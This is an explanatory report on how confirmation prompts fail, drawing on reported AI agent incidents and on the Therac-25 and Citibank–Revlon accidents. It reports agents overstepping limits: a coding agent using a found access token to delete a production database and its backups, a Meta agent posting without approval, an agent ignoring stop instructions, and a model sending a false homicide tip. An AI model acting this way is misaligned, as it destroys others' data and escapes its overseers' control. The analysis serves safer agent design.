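Standing refusals carry less risk than standing approvals. Yan's participants settled 26 of their 140 rules in advance, setting 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". The "never" rules blocked 31 actions outside the task without a prompt, while the "allow" rules let 15 through. This comparison understates the drawbacks of refusals, because ten of the 16 covered private data, which the task never required the assistant to read. In ordinary work, an outdated refusal could delay a payment the firm owes, but the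 bookkeeper can lift the refusal and pay.

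## Accident investigations involving outdated or unclear confirmations

Surveys show that people skim approval prompts, but not whether the skimming has hurt anyone. Bug reports can leave the cause of harm unclear. For example, nobody is known to have traced the Cursor user's lost files to a particular command. Accident investigators start from a known harm and work back to its causes, ideally with logs, sworn testimony and a test that reproduces the fault.

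No official or company investigation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to trace harm to an AI agent that acted on an outdated or ambiguous approval. In the closest cases, the agent had no approval, or its instructions didn't cover what it did. The better evidence about confirmations comes from a radiation therapy machine and a bank's loan software, two older systems without AI agents.

### Agents that acted without approval

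In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* relays the account of PocketOS founder Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task when it found mismatched credentials. It found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to send a deletion command, which erased the database and all its backups in nine seconds. No confirmation prompt appeared, and nothing limited what the token could do. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

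The evidence is mostly one founder's account of his own company's loss, and the OECD entry is an AI-generated summary. The agent also wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, but this is weak evidence because a model can write a plausible confession whatever the real cause was. If Crane's account is right, a better approval card would not have prevented the deletion, because the request never reached one. The token was the problem, which is why Bindschaedler and colleagues want the credential held only by the component that makes the final check.

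In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on a company forum. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, which draws on press reports about an internal incident report, the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, and that the employee who acted on the answer should have known better or made other checks.

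The missing approval is part of that chain of events, but it's unclear whether it was decisive. The engineer might have read the answer, found it convincing and approved it.

Futurism also mentions Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, who said that an agent nearly emptied her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Her case is the closest of these to an outdated approval, because she had given the agent control of her computer and then tried to take that control back. This is her own account, and no investigation explains why her instructions had no effect.

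In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a case that shows how unclear a standing permission can be. During an automated test in July, one of its models sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but didn't explicitly rule out submitting forms, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*. The police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The article mentions no approval request, so apparently nobody had a chance to refuse.

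### Therac-25: a correction that reached half the machine

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from government documents, lawsuits and correspondence. Leveson and Turner could explain more about two fatal accidents at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986 than about the others.

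The machine had two treatment modes, electrons for shallow tissue and X-rays for deeper tissue. X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode, partly because a cone-shaped filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. If the machine ran at the X-ray current while the filter was out of the beam, the patient received far too much radiation.

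On 21 March, the operator typed the prescription and noticed that she had entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed Return several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she pressed B to turn on the beam.

Two parts of the software used the mode she had typed. One positioned the turntable, and it applied her correction. The other had already looked up the beam settings for X-rays and was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for edits throughout, but a programming error made it check only during the first of several short waits. The operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, so this part never applied it.

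| Copy | Treatment mode after the correction |
|---|---|
| The operator's intention | Electron |
| The screen | Electron |
| The turntable | Electron |
| The beam settings | X-ray |

Leveson and Turner describe a related fault in how the software detected that data entry was complete. The software set a variable when the cursor reached the bottom of the form, and the variable stayed set if the operator moved back up to change something. The software could therefore treat the form as finished while she was still editing it.

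The beam settings were out of date, and the operator had no way to see this. "Verified" correctly indicated that the values she had set by hand in the treatment room matched those she had typed. Reading the screen more carefully would not have helped, because it showed the right mode. Pressing B did not specify a mode. It started whatever the machine was set up to do, just as a bare "yes" approves whatever payment is pending.

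The software did not appear to compare the beam settings, the turntable and the prescription just before the beam came on. That comparison would have stopped the treatment. A payment needs the same kind of recheck before execution.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug but also had protective circuits that worked independently of the software. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students used the machine. He traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the form. The circuits kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance. Few accident investigations allow a comparison of the same fault with and without an independent check, although these two machines also differed in other ways.

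The link between the quick edit and the overdose is also unusually well established. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, couldn't reproduce the error, and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The clinic resumed using the machine on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the error, and found that it depended on the speed of the editing. AECL reproduced it only after he explained this. The company measured a dose of 25,000 rads, whereas a typical single treatment is about 200.

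### "Malfunction 54" and the key to proceed

When the first Tyler patient received his overdose, the machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also reported a "treatment pause", which indicated a low-priority problem. The dose display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units requested. The operator pressed P to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again.

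At this second keypress, the screen wrongly showed an underdose after a massive overdose. The situation in the treatment room had also changed since the operator set up the treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table to find help when she pressed P. She could normally have seen him by video, but someone had unplugged the display, and the audio monitor was broken.

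The operator had little reason to suspect an emergency. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article by Leveson and Turner, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) memo saying that the operator's manual didn't explain the malfunction codes. The program also gave no warning when the radiation was too strong for the dose sensors to measure. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions because the machine often stopped and most messages had nothing to do with patient safety. In training, she had learned that it had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

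In this case, the "approval fatigue" that surveys measure had a physical consequence. The operators had seen many pauses, and as far as they knew, pressing P to restart had always been harmless. The software made it easy to keep doing this because it allowed five restarts before requiring a full reset.

In an earlier accident, in July 1985 at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the display showed "no dose" after each of several attempts, and the operator pressed P four times to resume treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. Leveson and Turner report that Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL that November to make dose-rate malfunctions end the treatment, so that operators could no longer resume it just by pressing P. AECL instead reduced the number of restarts allowed from five to three.

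The regulator's change would probably have prevented the second exposure at Tyler four months later, but it would not have prevented the first, which may have been enough to kill the patient on its own. Preventing the first exposure would have required the check on the machine's settings or a circuit that cut the beam immediately. The software at the time required three high readings in a row before it shut off the beam, which took 0.3 seconds. AECL later changed the machine to stop after a single high reading.

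AECL's first, cruder remedy was to tell clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts, so that operators who made a mistake would have to re-enter the whole prescription. The FDA objected that AECL's letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and implied that the inconvenience outweighed the need to disable the key. Clinics that don't know the reason for such a rule may well stop following it.

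Leveson and Turner put more weight on poor software engineering and on a design that relied on software for safety than on the user interface, which they call "a side issue." The accidents are therefore not mainly a lesson in screen design. Leveson and Turner also warn against naming a single cause. Their information has gaps, since Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The explanation of the software fault comes from AECL's description to the FDA, though Hager's tests support its main point, that quick edits caused the overdose.

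### Citibank: three approvals and one misunderstanding

In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling the payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send a routine interest payment of $7.8 million. Instead, according to East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022), it used its own money to pay off the entire $894 million loan, which wasn't due until 2023.

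In its 2021 decision, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, the federal trial court in New York found that the bank's loan software, Flexcube, offered no simple way to make the intended payment. The easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was for staff to enter a repayment of the entire loan, which triggered the interest payments, and divert the principal (the borrowed sum) to an internal Citibank account.

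Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* describes the screen on which a user tried to keep the principal in the bank. The user directed the line labelled "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account and told the system to override its default instruction. But the money would stay in the bank only if the user also selected the lines labelled "FRONT" and "FUND". Neither label indicates that the line affects where the principal goes.

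Citibank required one person to enter such a payment, another to check it, and a senior manager to approve it. Under the bank's manual, they had to set all three lines, but the court found that all of them believed setting "PRINCIPAL" alone was enough. The manager wrote that the entry looked good and that the principal was going to the internal account.

Before the payment went out, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm. The warning didn't show the amount or whether the money was interest, principal or both. Because $7.8 million was supposed to leave the bank, the warning was consistent with the payment everyone intended, and the person who saw it continued.

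In this accident, the staff were wrong about what their entry would do. The software stored exactly what they had entered, and the screen showed it accurately. Checks of a request ID, a digest and an expiry time would all have passed, because nothing changed between the approval and the transfer.

The staff could have seen that two lines were unselected and looked up the rule in the manual. But the warning omitted the most important fact, the total about to leave the bank, which the software could have displayed. A stronger check would have required someone to type the expected total before seeing the software's figure, and would have blocked the payment if the two differed. Here they would have differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The court had to decide who could keep the money, so it didn't test whether a different screen would have prevented the mistake, but a comparison by the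 software doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reads.

Requiring three people to approve an action helps much less if they all check the same screen with the same belief. If each reviewer misses one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one error in a thousand. But if their mistakes all come from a shared misunderstanding, all three will miss one in ten, and the extra reviewers will only add delay. A firm that asks both its bookkeeper and its owner to approve large payments would catch more errors if the owner checked the payment against the bank statement or invoice instead of looking at the same approval card.

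The later appeal concerned whether lenders could keep the money. Some recipients had returned it, but ten asset managers kept about 500 million dollars. The trial court accepted that Citibank had paid by mistake but let them keep the money under a New York rule that protects creditors who are paid what they are owed and don't know the payment was a mistake. In September 2022 the appeals court ruled for Citibank, holding that the rule didn't apply because the loan wasn't yet due and the lenders had reason to ask about the unexpected payment. Its decision left the findings about the screen and the three approvals in place.

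### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

In both older cases, a person had made the entry being confirmed: the Therac-25 operator typed the prescription herself, and Citibank's staff filled in the form. A bookkeeper who approves an agent's payment reviews a call that a model wrote. The model may have read invoices the bookkeeper hasn't opened, so the bookkeeper has less to check the call against. But someone who didn't write an entry may notice an odd amount that its author would overlook.

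The Therac-25's fault also came from fixed code, so Hager could reproduce it once he knew the right keystrokes. An agent given the same task twice may propose different calls, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the original sequence. They would need a stored record of the proposed call, what the card displayed and what the server executed. The published accounts of the agent accidents above contain no such record.

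It is harder to judge whether a check is independent in agent software than on the Therac-20, where a circuit could keep the beam off whatever the program did. This separation has weakened even in machinery. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. A second model reviewing an agent's payment may misread the invoice in the same way as the first, much as three Citibank employees shared a mistaken belief about one line on a form. A spending limit enforced by the bank is closer to the Therac-20's circuit, because it works even if both models are wrong.

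Developers can't use either accident to estimate how often approval requests go wrong. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in the two years before its first accident, but nobody recorded how many of those treatments involved a correction within eight seconds. Both cases are well known because the harm was so large. A 200-euro payment sent to the wrong person for the same reasons is unlikely to be studied by a physicist or lead to a trial or a published investigation.
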